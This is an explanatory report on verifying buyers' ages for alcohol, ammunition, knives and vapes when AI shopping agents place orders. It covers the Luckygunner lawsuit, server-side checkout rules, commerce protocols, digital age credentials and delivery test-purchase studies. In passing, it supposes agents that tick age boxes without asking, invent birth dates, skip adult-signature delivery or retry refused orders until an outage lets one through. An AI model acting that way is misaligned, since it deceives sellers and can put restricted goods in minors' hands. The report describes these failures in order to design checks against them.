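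AmmoLand's *New ATF Rule Will Allow Firearms to be Shipped to Your Door* (2026) describes the steps for a home delivery. The buyer would send the dealer a Form 4473 and a copy of a photo ID, and an identity service would check the buyer's proof of identity to a federal standard. The dealer would compare the buyer with the ID on a video call and run the background check. The gun could ship only after a seven-day wait and a notice to the local police chief. An AI agent could gather the paperwork, but the buyer would still have to appear on the call.

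Much of the gun trade dislikes the idea. *ATF's Skip-the-Counter Sales Proposal Divides Gun Industry* (Lickenbrock, 2026) reports that hundreds of dealers filed objections and that the industry's own trade association said it was "overwhelmingly opposed". Lickenbrock writes for an Everytown publication, but the trade association has no obvious reason to share Everytown's views.

Some dealers fear losing business to large websites, and others doubt the identity check. Wallace McClung, a home-based dealer with 34 years in IT, told ATF that identity theft and advances in AI made remote sales "very dangerous", according to The Western Journal's *ATF Rule Poised To Cause Classic Showdown*. A supporter quoted in the same article said remote sales would help buyers who live far from a dealer or have trouble travelling.

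A live video call is stronger evidence of the buyer's identity than anything most alcohol sellers collect. But the call would happen at least a week before the gun arrived, so a dealer using the new procedure should book a delivery that only the verified buyer can accept.

### Ammunition, and what the seller knows about age

Ammunition doesn't have to be handed over at a dealer's counter. Luckygunner, an online ammunition seller based in Tennessee, notes in its *Reply in Support of Petition for Review* (2021) that the FBI's background check system isn't open to ammunition sales. It also acknowledges that some states require ID for these sales, and refers to the laws of Connecticut, Illinois and New Jersey.

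Section 922(x) of the federal criminal code prohibits anyone from selling handgun ammunition to a person the seller "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is under 18. The ban covers ammunition suitable for use only in a handgun, and some cartridges also fit rifles. A product filter should treat doubtful cartridges as handgun ammunition.

In England, a shop that sells wine to a child has to prove that it took all reasonable steps to check the buyer's age. Under section 922(x), whoever brings the case has to show what the ammunition seller knew or had reason to believe. A seller that learns nothing about its customers may therefore be legally safer than one that asks. The lawsuit against Luckygunner was largely about whether the law protects sellers in this way.

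### The Luckygunner case

On May 18, 2018, a 17-year-old student killed 10 people and wounded 13 at Santa Fe High School in Texas. He used guns belonging to his parents and ammunition from Luckygunner. Everytown Law's *Merits Brief of the Real Parties in Interest* (2021) gives the families' account of the sale, which was never tested at trial.

According to the families, the student bought handgun and shotgun ammunition on March 2, using his real name and a gift card. The site, which advertised its ordering system as "100% automated", didn't ask for ID or a birth date and approved the order in under two minutes. He declined the option of an adult signature at delivery. Red Stag Fulfillment, a related company, shipped the order through FedEx. He bought more shotgun ammunition within two weeks.

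The site had a terms-and-conditions box that included a statement that the customer was not under 21. Luckygunner argued that this statement was all it knew about the buyer's age. The families replied that the company's records appeared not to show that he had ticked the box.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 law, shields gun and ammunition sellers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so the families needed an exception to sue. One exception covers sellers that knowingly break a law on gun or ammunition sales. The families argued that it applied to Luckygunner under the doctrine of deliberate ignorance, which treats people as knowing a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. They compared the site to a shop whose cashiers all wear blindfolds.

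Luckygunner answered that section 922(x) depends on what a seller actually knew about a particular sale and creates no duty to ask. It cited a Texas appeals court decision that overturned a $5.5 million verdict against Walmart for this reason under a neighbouring provision. It also argued that a company can't be deliberately blind to a fact it asks customers to confirm, and that if the checkbox counted against it, Luckygunner would have been better off not asking.

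That is a fair criticism of a rule that penalizes a company more for a weak check than for no check. But the families' theory didn't depend on the box, because they objected to the whole design, in which the company expected minors to try to buy and left out every step that might have identified them.

The trial court denied the companies' motion to dismiss in March 2021 and ordered them to pay the families' legal fees for that motion. In May the Fourteenth Court of Appeals found in *In re Luckygunner, LLC* (2021) that the companies had not shown a clear abuse of discretion. The Texas Supreme Court asked for full briefs, then denied the companies' request in February 2022 without an opinion, according to the Supreme Court of Texas Blog's *In re Luckygunner, LLC*. That November, the trial court dismissed the founders and the parent company because it lacked jurisdiction over them, but kept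 Red Stag in the case.

In these rulings, the courts assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as Texas courts do at this stage of a case. No court found that Luckygunner had broken the law, and whether deliberate ignorance can satisfy section 922(x) is still undecided.

The parties settled on February 9, 2023. Luckygunner must maintain an age verification system at the point of sale for all ammunition, and must refuse to sell to anyone who is under 21 or whose age it can't verify, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *Everytown Law Announces Settlement Agreement* (2023). The other terms are confidential.

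The agreement binds only one seller, ABC13 reported, but it goes well beyond federal law, which sets no minimum age for buying shotgun ammunition from an unlicensed seller and doesn't expressly require any seller to verify age. The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights site, nevertheless argued that the families' lawyers had come away with nothing.

### When the buyer is automated too

If an AI agent had placed the student's order, his first instruction might have been the last decision made by a person on either side. Luckygunner's argument about the terms box would also have been weaker, because the agent might have ticked the box without asking him.

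An agent could also give the seller more information than a web form does. If the operator tells the seller that the user is 16, the seller has reasonable cause to believe it and can't lawfully sell that user handgun ammunition. A seller that turned off access to this information would resemble the blindfolded cashier much more than a seller that never had access. No court appears to have considered this question.

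The settlement's rule avoids the problem because the seller refuses the sale unless it has verified the buyer's age, whether a person or an agent fills in the form. An agent should never drop an adult-signature option to save a few dollars.

### Knives in the United Kingdom: a check at both stages

UK law on knives shows what a rule for both checkout and delivery can look like. In England and Wales, it is an offence to sell most knives to anyone under 18. Under changes made by the Offensive Weapons Act 2019, which took effect in April 2022, an online seller charged with this offence can rely on its precautions only if it meets several conditions:

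- It had a system for checking buyers' ages that was likely to prevent sales to under-18s.
- It marked the package as containing a blade and as suitable for delivery only to an adult.
- It took all reasonable precautions to ensure that the package reached the hands of an adult.
- It didn't send the package to a locker.

A ticked box would probably not meet the first condition, and even a good age check at checkout wouldn't make it acceptable to leave the parcel on the porch.

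These conditions still allow any adult to accept the knife. If a 16-year-old orders one through his mother's verified account, his grandfather can take delivery. In early 2025 the government announced stricter rules, to be introduced through its Crime and Policing Bill. Buyers would have to show photo ID when ordering and again at delivery, and the courier would hand the package only to the buyer.

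Ministers can bring parts of an Act into force on different dates, so a knife seller should check the commencement regulations before settling its procedure. The stricter design would stop the grandfather from accepting the parcel. It would stop the order only if the seller compared the ID with the person ordering, for example through a new photograph, instead of accepting a copy of the mother's licence that the agent had on file.

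## Checking age at the seller's checkout when an agent is the visitor

A law that makes buyers show ID when they order, as the planned British knife rules would, works only if the seller's checkout can hold the order until they do. Many online age checks can't do this because they are part of a web page designed for a person to read. An agent connected directly to the seller never loads that page, and a browser agent loads it but may answer the age question without asking its user.

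An age box ticked by an agent can do more harm than a missing answer. The seller might notice an omission, but the ticked box leaves a timestamped record that the customer confirmed being over 21, when no human confirmed anything. Asking for a typed birth date doesn't help, because an agent can take one from the user's profile or make one up.

### Why the check belongs on the seller's server

A web shop runs some of its code in the customer's browser and some on its own server. Browser code can show an age question and disable the payment button, but an agent that sends its order straight to the server never runs that code. Shopify's software runs many online shops, and its guide *About cart and checkout validation* gives blocking customers under 18 as an example of a browser check. The guide also warns that people can bypass browser checks, and recommends server checks for any rule that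 could affect the business. That includes an age limit if the shop could lose its licence for breaking it.

A server-side rule can inspect each cart and stop the order. According to Shopify's *Cart and Checkout Validation Function API* (2025), these rules also cover express checkouts such as Apple Pay and Google Pay. A whisky seller's rule could reject any order that contains a restricted product unless the server holds valid proof of the buyer's age. That proof has to come from outside the order form, because a server that only checks that the "over 21" field contains "yes" is still relying on self-declaration.

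Sellers may lose an age check without noticing when they start selling through AI assistants. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026) warn that blocks a seller has added to its checkout page may not appear when a customer buys through an assistant. The seller remains responsible for the sale and has to decide whether to switch the assistant off.

The age-check company Yoti offers Shopify sellers a pop-up for the whole site or a button that appears at checkout only when the cart contains a product tagged as restricted. The button is better for human visitors, because someone who buys only tonic never sees it. But if an assistant omits the button, an order for whisky could go through unless a server-side rule also requires the age-check result. A seller can check this by placing a test order through each assistant it has enabled.

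Sellers on other platforms have similar tools. Brannon's list includes WooCommerce's Store API and Adobe Commerce's order validators, both of which can check an order on the server. It also includes BigCommerce's Open Checkout and Checkout SDK, but these mainly change what happens in the customer's browser, so a seller would still need a server-side check.

The seller must also choose what happens to orders when the age check stops working. Essential Checkout Extensions, a Shopify app, can either allow or block the order, and its help page recommends blocking for age limits. Blocking loses some legitimate sales during an outage. Allowing orders through is riskier with agents than with people, because an agent can keep retrying a refused order until an attempt coincides with an outage.

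### A whisky order through the Universal Commerce Protocol

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard that agents and sellers use to exchange orders. Google, Shopify and Amazon's Alexa+ assistant use it. A seller publishes a profile on its website listing the functions it supports, and the agent's operator publishes its own. Only functions listed in both profiles are active.

Suppose a 38-year-old man in Denver asks his AI assistant for a $60 single malt from a licensed local shop. The shop and the assistant both allow alcohol orders, though Google's in-assistant checkout would not. The assistant opens a checkout by sending the product and the delivery address. The shop's server replies with the order's current state, including one of the six status values that UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines.

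| Status | Meaning | In the whisky order |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong, and the agent should try to fix it | The agent hasn't sent an email address |
| `requires_escalation` | The buyer has to act | The shop has no proof of the man's age |
| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has everything it needs | The man has proved his age and chosen a delivery time |
| `complete_in_progress` | The shop has accepted the order and is processing it | The payment is going through, and the agent can no longer change the order |
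| `completed` | The order exists | The shop sends a confirmation email |
| `canceled` | The checkout has expired or is no longer valid | The man never responded |

The shop sets the status. UCP requires the logic behind it to be deterministic, meaning the same facts always produce the same result, so the shop can't leave the age decision to its own chatbot.

The shop's reply also lists any errors, each with a severity that determines what the agent does next. A seller can easily choose the wrong severity. If the shop marks the missing age as `recoverable`, the agent will try to fix the problem itself and resubmit the order. This is ideal for a badly formatted phone number, but for a birth date the agent may send whatever date it has.

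Two other severities bring in the buyer, and both give the order the status `requires_escalation`:

- `requires_buyer_input` means that the order is incomplete because the seller needs something it can't collect through the direct connection. The Denver shop would use this for a new customer who hasn't proved his age.
- `requires_buyer_review` means that the order is complete, but a policy or regulation requires the buyer to authorise it. The shop would use this if it verified the man's age last year and now wants him to confirm that he is the one ordering.

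The agent first fixes any recoverable problems, such as the missing email address, then hands the order to the man through a web link called the `continue_url`. The shop must supply this link whenever it escalates an order. The link should preserve the order, so that his whisky is still in the cart when he opens the page. The checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another limit. Once the man proves his age on the shop's page, the server records the result against the checkout, and he can pay there or go back to the assistant.

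The link doesn't identify the person who opens it. On the family's kitchen tablet from the earlier example, the son could open it, or a browser agent might open it and tick any box on the page. The page therefore needs a check that neither the son nor the agent can pass with the mother's stored details.

Handing the buyer over for an age check requires little new work from agents' developers. Shopify's *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP* describes sending the buyer to the seller's site as the path most agents take. Even when an agent has permission to complete orders, it may have to hand the checkout to the buyer, for example because the buyer's bank requires a security check. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer describes an order with all its item, delivery and buyer details in place. The system still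 blocked the agent from completing it and requested the buyer's review.

UCP also has a warning that sellers could mistake for an age check. Amazon's instructions for Alexa+ tell sellers to send legal notices, including age restrictions, as a "disclosure". The assistant must display the disclosure beside the product and can't let the user dismiss it, but the disclosure doesn't stop the order. A shop that sends only "You must be 21 to buy this" is doing no more than the pop-up does. It also needs to send one of the two errors that bring in the buyer. Alexa+ hands over the order when it receives one.

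Google's list of error codes for UCP sellers doesn't include one for age. The closest is `item_ineligible`, which means that the item exists but customers can't buy it through UCP. This is the right code for the seller to return if a restricted product reaches Google's checkout by mistake.

### Claims about the buyer

An agent can also send claims about the buyer, such as membership of a loyalty scheme. UCP treats these as unproven until the seller verifies them. The seller may provisionally lower a price or give access to a product based on a claim, but once it has accepted the claim, it can't complete the order until it verifies the claim or the agent withdraws it. The seller can ignore claims it doesn't recognise, and these don't block the order.

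The specification uses a student discount as an example. The agent claims that the buyer is a student, and the shop provisionally takes 10 percent off. The shop also returns an "Action", a task that somebody has to complete. Here, the Action contains a link to a page for verifying student status. The order stays incomplete until the buyer proves they are a student. If the proof fails, the agent can try again or withdraw the claim, which removes the discount.

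The same steps could work for age. The following version is an illustration and not part of the standard:

1. The agent claims that the buyer is over 21. It sends no birth date, because UCP requires claims to be non-identifying.
2. The shop keeps the whisky in the cart, returns an age-verification Action with a link, and leaves the order incomplete.
3. The man opens the link and proves his age with a credential on his phone.
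4. The verification company sends the result directly to the shop's server, so the agent has no opportunity to alter it.
5. The shop removes the Action, and the order can proceed.
6. If he can't prove his age, the shop removes the whisky and offers to sell him the rest of the order.

The shop must require verified proof of age for every sale of the whisky, whether or not the agent makes an "over 21" claim. In the student example, a student who withdraws the claim pays full price, which harms nobody. If the shop handled whisky the same way, an agent could avoid the age check and still buy the bottle by withdrawing the "over 21" claim or never making it.

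UCP otherwise has no obvious place for age. The buyer record in UCP's *Schema Reference* has fields for a name, an email address and a phone number, but not for a birth date. A separate `signals` field carries information that helps the seller authorise orders and prevent abuse. It accepts only what the operator has observed directly or what a third party has attested in a way the seller can check, not the buyer's own claims. An operator might be able to send a signed age credential there, but not a birth date that the buyer typed at sign-up.

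UCP doesn't seem to have an official extension for age yet. UCP's *Core Concepts* lists ten extensions, including ones for discounts, loyalty schemes and tips on food deliveries, but none for age. The list only gives examples, and any company can publish an extension under its own web domain without approval, so a private one for age may exist.

A private extension works only with agents that also support it, so the shop would still need `requires_escalation` for other agents. Actions may not work everywhere either, because Amazon has tied Alexa+ to the April 8, 2026 version of UCP, which appears to predate them. For now, the handoff is the more dependable way to check age.

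### What mandates and agent identification prove

In an ordinary UCP purchase, a person has to review and submit the order on a screen that the AI model doesn't control. But if the agent and the seller both support mandates under AP2, a Google protocol for payments by agents, the agent can place the order without anyone reviewing it first.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the order the seller signed. If the agent swapped a $60 whisky for a $300 one after the user approved the order, the fingerprint would not match and the seller would have to reject it.

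When the user is present, they see and approve the final order. Otherwise, they approve a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs an order within those limits. The seller must check the order against each limit that applies. In some cases, the seller relies on a list of agent providers that it trusts to have obtained the user's approval, without seeing the user's own signature.

None of this involves the user's age. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and one that excluded alcohol would be useful to families. If the mother's mandate ruled out alcohol, the shop would have to reject her son's gin because she hadn't authorised the purchase, without anyone learning his age. A broad approval for groceries, with no exclusions, could still let the gin through.

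Card companies are building similar systems. According to Brannon, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's authorisation to the agent's instructions and the resulting purchase, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps sellers tell a genuine agent from an ordinary bot. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for replacing passwords, began developing shared standards in 2026, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. American Express lets cardholders link agents to their cards and review planned purchases in its app, according to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*.

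| Evidence | What it shows the seller | What the seller still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The order matches what a user approved, or fits limits the user set | How old that user is |
| Verifiable Intent | The purchase follows from the cardholder's authorisation | How old the cardholder is |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The visitor is a genuine agent | Who is giving it instructions |
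| UCP claim of "over 21" | The agent has claimed that the buyer is old enough | Whether that is true |
| Valid age credential | A trusted issuer has confirmed that the holder is old enough | Whether the holder asked for this order |

Agent identification still helps with age checks indirectly, because it tells the shop when to require a handoff.

Card payments could include an age check in future. EMVCo, which the major card networks own, maintains 3-D Secure, the system banks use to ask cardholders to confirm online payments. EMVCo's *Attribute Verification Message Extension* lets a seller ask for other facts in the same step, including the cardholder's age or date of birth. This approach is promising because banks generally know their customers' birth dates and the buyer may have to respond to the bank anyway.

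But support for the extension is optional, so a seller can't assume a particular bank will answer. The extension also works for requests a seller makes when the cardholder isn't taking part. Such an answer would be about the cardholder, who may not be the person instructing the agent.

### How an age credential works

Several US states issue mobile driving licences, which people keep on their phones. These licences can contain a separate "over 21" statement, so people can prove they are old enough to buy whisky without revealing their birth date, name or address.

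To make this possible, the state creates a digital fingerprint of each fact on the licence, mixing in a random value so that nobody can guess the fact from its fingerprint, and signs the list of fingerprints. When a seller asks whether the owner is over 21, the phone sends that one fact, its random value and the signed list. The seller's software recalculates the fingerprint and confirms that it appears on the list. The seller learns nothing useful from the other fingerprints.

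The seller also needs to know that nobody has copied the licence from another phone. The owner's phone holds a secret key that never leaves it, and the signed licence contains the matching public key. The seller sends a new random number each time, the phone signs it with the secret key, and the seller checks the signature. Someone with only a stolen copy of the licence can't produce that signature, and a recording of an earlier reply fails because the number has changed.

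This ties the credential to a phone, but the seller wants to tie it to a person. Phones usually make that link by requiring a face, fingerprint or passcode. This protection is weaker in families, because parents tell their children passcodes and sometimes add a child's fingerprint to their own phones.

In the UK, OfDIA's *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age* (2026) describes two stronger methods that a registered provider might use for alcohol sales. One compares the customer's face in real time with an image the provider captured when the customer set up the proof. The other combines a PIN with a photo shown on the till, which staff compare with the customer. An online shop has no till staff to check a photo, so the live face comparison suits it better.

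OfDIA acknowledges that an older sibling might lend a proof of age to a younger one. It expects providers to manage this risk but doesn't prescribe how, and it warns sellers that being on the government register doesn't guarantee that a provider's service meets the conditions for alcohol. An online seller should therefore ask what would stop a 19-year-old from unlocking the proof and handing the phone to his 16-year-old brother. A face comparison made only when the proof was set up wouldn't prevent this.

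The EU is developing a common proof of age for its member states. ageverification.dev's *Architecture and Technical Specifications* cover use on phones, tablets, laptops and desktop computers, and include a plan to move the proof into the EU's digital identity wallets. ageverification.dev's *Annex A AV Profile* is for governments and the organisations they choose to build the system.

The specifications leave many details of enrolment to each country, so one country may check its users more strictly than another. A wine merchant that ships to France and Italy might still read both countries' proofs with the same software.

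Sellers should also check that the credential proves what the law requires for that product and place. Proof of being over 18 isn't enough for whisky in Denver, and from January 2027 it won't be enough for tobacco in England, where the buyer must have been born before 2009.

### Should the holder confirm every purchase?

If an agent can present a credential without approval, anyone who can instruct the agent can use that credential, including the son. A wallet that requires the mother to approve each order on her own phone gives her a chance to stop her son's order.

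There are reasonable objections to asking every time. Someone with a disability may use an agent because phone prompts are difficult for them. A customer who gets the same bottle every month gains little from approving it twelve times a year. People who receive too many prompts also tend to approve them without reading them.

These objections justify fewer prompts, but not giving an agent unlimited use of its owner's credential. Most households buy restricted goods much less often than groceries, so a prompt for each new restricted order shouldn't be much of a burden. For a bottle ordered every month, the owner could approve the product, shop, address and period once, where the law allows it, and the wallet would prompt them again if any of these changed. Wallets should offer people who can't use a face scan or fingerprint other ways to confirm, instead of letting the agent confirm for them.

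The seller usually can't tell from a valid signature whether anybody looked at the phone, so it has to choose credentials and providers whose rules require the holder's approval. It also has to send a new request for each order so that an agent can't reuse an old reply.

Privacy is a good reason to reuse an age check. If a customer shows a passport to one provider and uses the result at twelve shops, at most one company keeps a copy of the passport. If each shop ran its own document check, as many as twelve companies could hold a copy, and criminals would need to break into only one of them to steal it.

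If a proof of age looks identical every time, shops that compare their records could tell that the same person bought whisky from one and vapes from another. If each check also contacts the proof's provider, the provider can build a list of the shops. A wallet can avoid the first problem by storing a batch of single-use proofs, each with a different key, and the second by letting shops check signatures without contacting the provider.

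Single-use age proofs do less to protect whisky buyers' privacy, because the shop has their names and addresses anyway. Keeping the proof from the agent's operator protects buyers' privacy more. The operator knows about the order because its agent placed it, but it doesn't need evidence of the buyer's age. If the buyer's wallet sends an encrypted proof directly to the seller, the operator never has a readable copy.

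Someone who was over 21 last year is still over 21, so where the law allows it, a shop can also reuse its earlier age check and ask the customer only to confirm the new order. That confirmation has to come from the person the shop verified, for example through a face or fingerprint check on the phone they registered at the time. This seems the best compromise in most cases, because the shop doesn't collect another document and a son can't use his mother's age check without her phone and her approval.

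### Records that connect the order to the age check

Brannon advises sellers to save the agent's verified identity and the customer's authorisation, and to link both to the age-check result and the order number. A seller that keeps these records in separate systems may be able to prove each fact but not that they all belong to the same purchase.

Every UCP order includes the ID of the checkout that produced it, so the seller can link the age-check result to the order by storing it under the same ID. The seller has to do this itself because the standard buyer record has no field for age.

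| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its verified identity, its operator, and whether it used a direct connection or a browser |
| Authorisation | The checkout mandate and receipt, or the time and method of the customer's approval on the seller's own page |
| Age check | The result, the age limit it tested, the method, the date, the provider's reference number, and how the holder confirmed |
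| Order | The checkout ID, products, delivery address, changes of status, and the delivery service the seller booked |

Under AP2, the seller must issue a receipt whether it accepts or rejects a checkout mandate. It should keep records of the rejections too, because five refused whisky orders from one account in an evening may show that somebody is testing the age check. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a seller could recover a lost one. A seller should therefore save its own copy of each mandate rather than rely on the agent's operator to have one years later.

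The seller should also record which products it had marked as restricted when the customer ordered. If somebody adds a missing age restriction to a whisky listing the following week, the current catalogue will show the whisky as restricted, and the seller will have trouble explaining why the age check didn't run.

Unless the law demands more, the seller needs to record only a result such as "over 21, verified on December 3" and the provider's reference number. The seller can delete the image of the identity document or never receive it. The combined record still shows what each customer drinks and where they live, so the seller should restrict access to it and delete it when the legal retention period ends.

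## Checking ID at the door and measuring how often checks fail

An age check at the door works only if the courier does it, and couriers often don't. Researchers and regulators measure the failure rate with test purchases, in which a minor or young-looking adult tries to get restricted goods under supervision. In most published delivery tests, at least a fifth of deliveries went ahead without a proper check.

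### What the courier does

Same-day couriers work from an app. Stuart's *Age-verified delivery process*, a guide for a British delivery company's couriers, and Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Consumer Protection, DMHAS Test Alcohol Delivery Service Compliance* (2025) describe similar steps:

1. The seller flags the order as age-restricted, and the app prompts the courier to take extra steps.
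2. The courier asks the recipient for ID. Stuart's couriers must also check that the recipient's name matches the name on the order.
3. The courier compares the photo with the recipient's face, reads the birth date and, with most apps, scans the ID.
4. If the ID is fake or the recipient is too young, the courier takes the goods back to the shop.

With a parcel carrier such as FedEx or UPS, the seller books an adult-signature service, and the label shows the driver that the parcel needs an age check.

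Scanning mainly prevents mistakes with dates. Willamette Week's *State liquor commission undercover stings plunge* (2026) describes an Oregon shop employee who checked the licence of a tester who had just turned 20, miscalculated the tester's age and failed the test. According to Convenience Store, Stuart says its couriers have complied on more than 97 percent of age-restricted deliveries since it introduced scanning, compared with an industry average of about 40 percent. Stuart sells this service, so a seller should ask to see the audit behind the figure.

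A scanner can accept a forged card. The Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission's *OLCC Board Reviews Shift in Alcohol Compliance Posture* (2024) reports that an inspector confiscated ten fake IDs at an event and later scanned them, and the scanner accepted all ten. The commission also found that when staff scan IDs, they often don't check whether the card matches the person holding it.

A courier can still hand over the goods after a scan correctly shows that the buyer is underage. In a California test in February 2024, an Uber Eats driver asked a 17-year-old for ID, held his phone over her licence as if scanning it, and gave her a six-pack of beer. His app had alerted him that she was underage. He told investigators he was going to try to get the beer back, according to the California Alcoholic Beverage Control Appeals Board's *California Fine Wine & Spirits, LLC v. Department of Alcoholic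 Beverage Control* (2025). Sellers should count a refusal only when the goods come back, because Uber Eats cancelled this order and a seller that looked only at order statuses might have counted it as a refusal.

### Where the check breaks down

A courier who doesn't know that a box contains vapes has no reason to ask for ID. Leas (2026), in *From Click to Doorstep*, reports that only 8.2 percent of online vape retailers in a California study labelled their packages "tobacco", which federal law requires. Of the rest, 10.7 percent put their real business name on the package, so most couriers couldn't have guessed the contents from the sender's name.

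Couriers who do know may lose time or money by refusing. New South Wales bans companies from financially penalising same-day drivers who refuse a delivery because they can't verify the recipient's age. Yet nearly one in ten drivers who had refused a delivery said their employer had penalised them, according to Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Review of Alcohol Delivery Reforms* (2023). Delivery companies could remove much of this pressure by paying for the return trip as well as the trip to the door.

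In New South Wales, drivers may hand a same-day alcohol delivery only to the adult named on the order or a person the buyer has nominated. Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Review of the alcohol delivery reforms* (2023) describes drivers who suffered verbal abuse, and in extreme cases needed hospital treatment, after refusing to give alcohol to another adult. The review found little evidence that the rule reduces harm.

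The rule is more clearly useful when a child orders through a parent's agent. If the order is in the mother's name, the driver must refuse both the son and the grandfather. The son can get around this only if the agent lets him name his grandfather as the recipient, so a seller should ask the verified account holder to approve any new recipient. The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Comprehensive Alcohol Delivery Policy Recommendations* (2023) proposes a stricter rule, under which the same adult must order, pay for and receive the alcohol. That would rule out gifts and make office deliveries, which New South Wales companies already find difficult, even harder.

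Leaving the box on the porch avoids every one of these conflicts, and it also means that nobody checks anything.

### What an agent can change about the delivery

An agent that looks for the cheapest or fastest delivery may choose one without an age check because the list of options doesn't mention age. It may also apply a standing instruction the user wrote for groceries, such as "leave at the door", to an order that includes gin.

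ID checks can fail more often at collection than at delivery. *Alcohol Access* (2025), a three-year American study, found that staff failed to check ID properly for 90 percent of customers who picked up online alcohol orders inside a restaurant or grocery store. The failure rate for third-party delivery drivers was 26.7 percent. An agent that switches to collection to save a $6 delivery fee may therefore make a proper ID check less likely.

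The seller can prevent most of this on its own server. It should attach the age-checked delivery service to the product, so that putting gin in the cart removes every other delivery option. It should discard "leave at door" instructions for that order, including any typed into the notes, and show the courier only instructions that allow an ID check. Collection orders also need a flag so that staff at the collection desk know to ask for ID.

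### Underage buyers at online checkouts

In July 2011, Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl of the University of North Carolina ran the first major test of online alcohol sales. They had eight people aged 18 to 20 order from 100 popular websites, using prepaid Visa cards and showing their real ID when asked. *Online retailers, shipping companies give minors access to alcohol, study finds* (UNC Center for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention, 2012) reports that 45 orders succeeded and age checks stopped 28. The remaining 27 must have failed for other reasons.

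Sellers had flagged 47 orders for an age check at delivery. FedEx and UPS drivers properly refused 34 percent of these, or about 16. They left 36 percent at the door and handed 30 percent to the underage buyer, sometimes after looking at an ID that showed the buyer was too young. The door check therefore failed about two times in three. If the 16 refusals are among the 28 orders that age checks stopped, age checks at checkout stopped only about 12.

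Williams then led a study, published in 2015, in which teenagers tried to buy e-cigarettes from 98 websites. Eighteen attempts failed for reasons unrelated to age checks, such as broken websites. Age checks stopped five of the other 80 attempts, so the teenagers succeeded in almost 94 percent of those 80, according to UNC Lineberger. Five sellers claimed to use a delivery company's age check, but none did.

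The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the teenagers in the second could enter false birth dates and falsely tick boxes. An AI agent that passes on a user's true birth date resembles the 2011 buyers, while one that ticks whatever box the page requires resembles the teenagers.

For a more recent study, *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California* (Donaldson, Beard and colleagues, 2023), four adult researchers posed as buyers under 21 on 26 vape websites, before and after California restricted flavoured products. They got as far as giving card details in 12 of 23 attempts in 2022 and 14 of 23 in 2023. They never submitted an order, so some sellers might have stopped the sale later, and four websites said they would check age at delivery.

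Promises to check ID at the door deserve some doubt. A team at the University of California San Diego had 16 people order flavoured vapes from 78 websites, and 105 of 156 attempted orders arrived. Delivery staff scanned only one buyer's ID, according to KRDO. *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations*, the team's paper, reports that 78 percent of buyers had no contact with the person delivering. It also reports that 81 percent of the deliveries came by US mail, although federal law generally bans mailing vapes. These figures measure missing checks, not sales to minors, but a minor would have faced the same lack of checks.

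### Young adults at the door

Tests with young adults are easier to run legally than tests with minors. Tests with young adults show whether couriers ask for ID, but not whether a courier who sees an underage person's ID will refuse to hand over the order.

Movendi International's *Age verification failure in alcohol online sales and on-demand delivery* (2022) describes a British test for the charity Alcohol Change UK. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Retail technology innovations expose risk of underage sales* (2021) reports results from Serve Legal, which sells test purchases and has an interest in finding failures. *Test Purchasing of Same-Day and Rapid Online Alcohol Home Delivery* covers weekend evening orders in two Australian cities, where deliveries usually took less than an hour. Volunteers in Oregon ordered alcohol on their phones and recorded what drivers did, according to Willamette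 Week's *Home delivery companies aren't checking IDs when dropping off booze* (2022).

| Test | Recipients | Deliveries without a proper ID check |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol Change UK | Aged 18 or 19 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Serve Legal, rapid delivery | Young mystery shoppers | 55% |
| Serve Legal, standard home delivery | Young mystery shoppers | 28% |
| Perth, Australia | Aged 18 to 24 | 24% |
| Geelong, Australia | Aged 18 to 24 | 21% |
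| Oregon | Volunteers aged 21 or over | More than a third, and nearly half for those aged 21 to 23 |

The Oregon figure isn't quite comparable with the others because most of the failures there involved drivers who didn't compare the photo with the buyer's face. A test that records only whether the driver asked for ID would count those deliveries as passes. The Serve Legal results suggest that delivery speed matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because rapid couriers in Perth and Geelong did better than the standard couriers in Serve Legal's tests.

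A small Australian survey fits these results. Turning Point's *Alcohol Ordering Summary* (2026) questioned 21 people who deliver alcohol, and only about half said they mostly asked younger-looking recipients for proof of age.

### Regulators' tests with minors

Washington State has published some of the most detailed figures. Between August 2021 and August 2023, its regulator made 155 delivery checks with underage buyers, and deliverers complied in 55 percent of them. Annual compliance for deliveries rose from 51 percent in 2021 to 61 percent in 2023. Compliance in on-site and kerbside checks was 80 percent. Deliveries from shops complied 77 percent of the time, but those from restaurants and similar businesses complied only 37 percent of the time, so an average for all alcohol deliveries can hide a large difference between sellers.

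Oregon's regulator reported 76 percent compliance in its first two operations on app deliveries in 2024. The number of undercover checks in the state has since fallen sharply, according to Willamette Week, so later figures may be based on fewer tests.

California's results appear to have improved, but it is unclear by how much. In April 2020 the state regulator ordered about 200 alcoholic drinks. It reported that 25 percent of the deliveries reached minors, and that third-party delivery companies failed 80 percent of the time. About two years later, a spokesperson put the violation rate at 14 percent, according to R Street Institute's *Alcohol Delivery and Underage Drinking in California*. The institute, a think tank that supports alcohol delivery, compares this with the 80 percent rate for third-party companies. But if the 14 percent covers all deliveries, the fairer comparison is with 25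 percent. The spokesperson didn't say how many orders the new figure covered.

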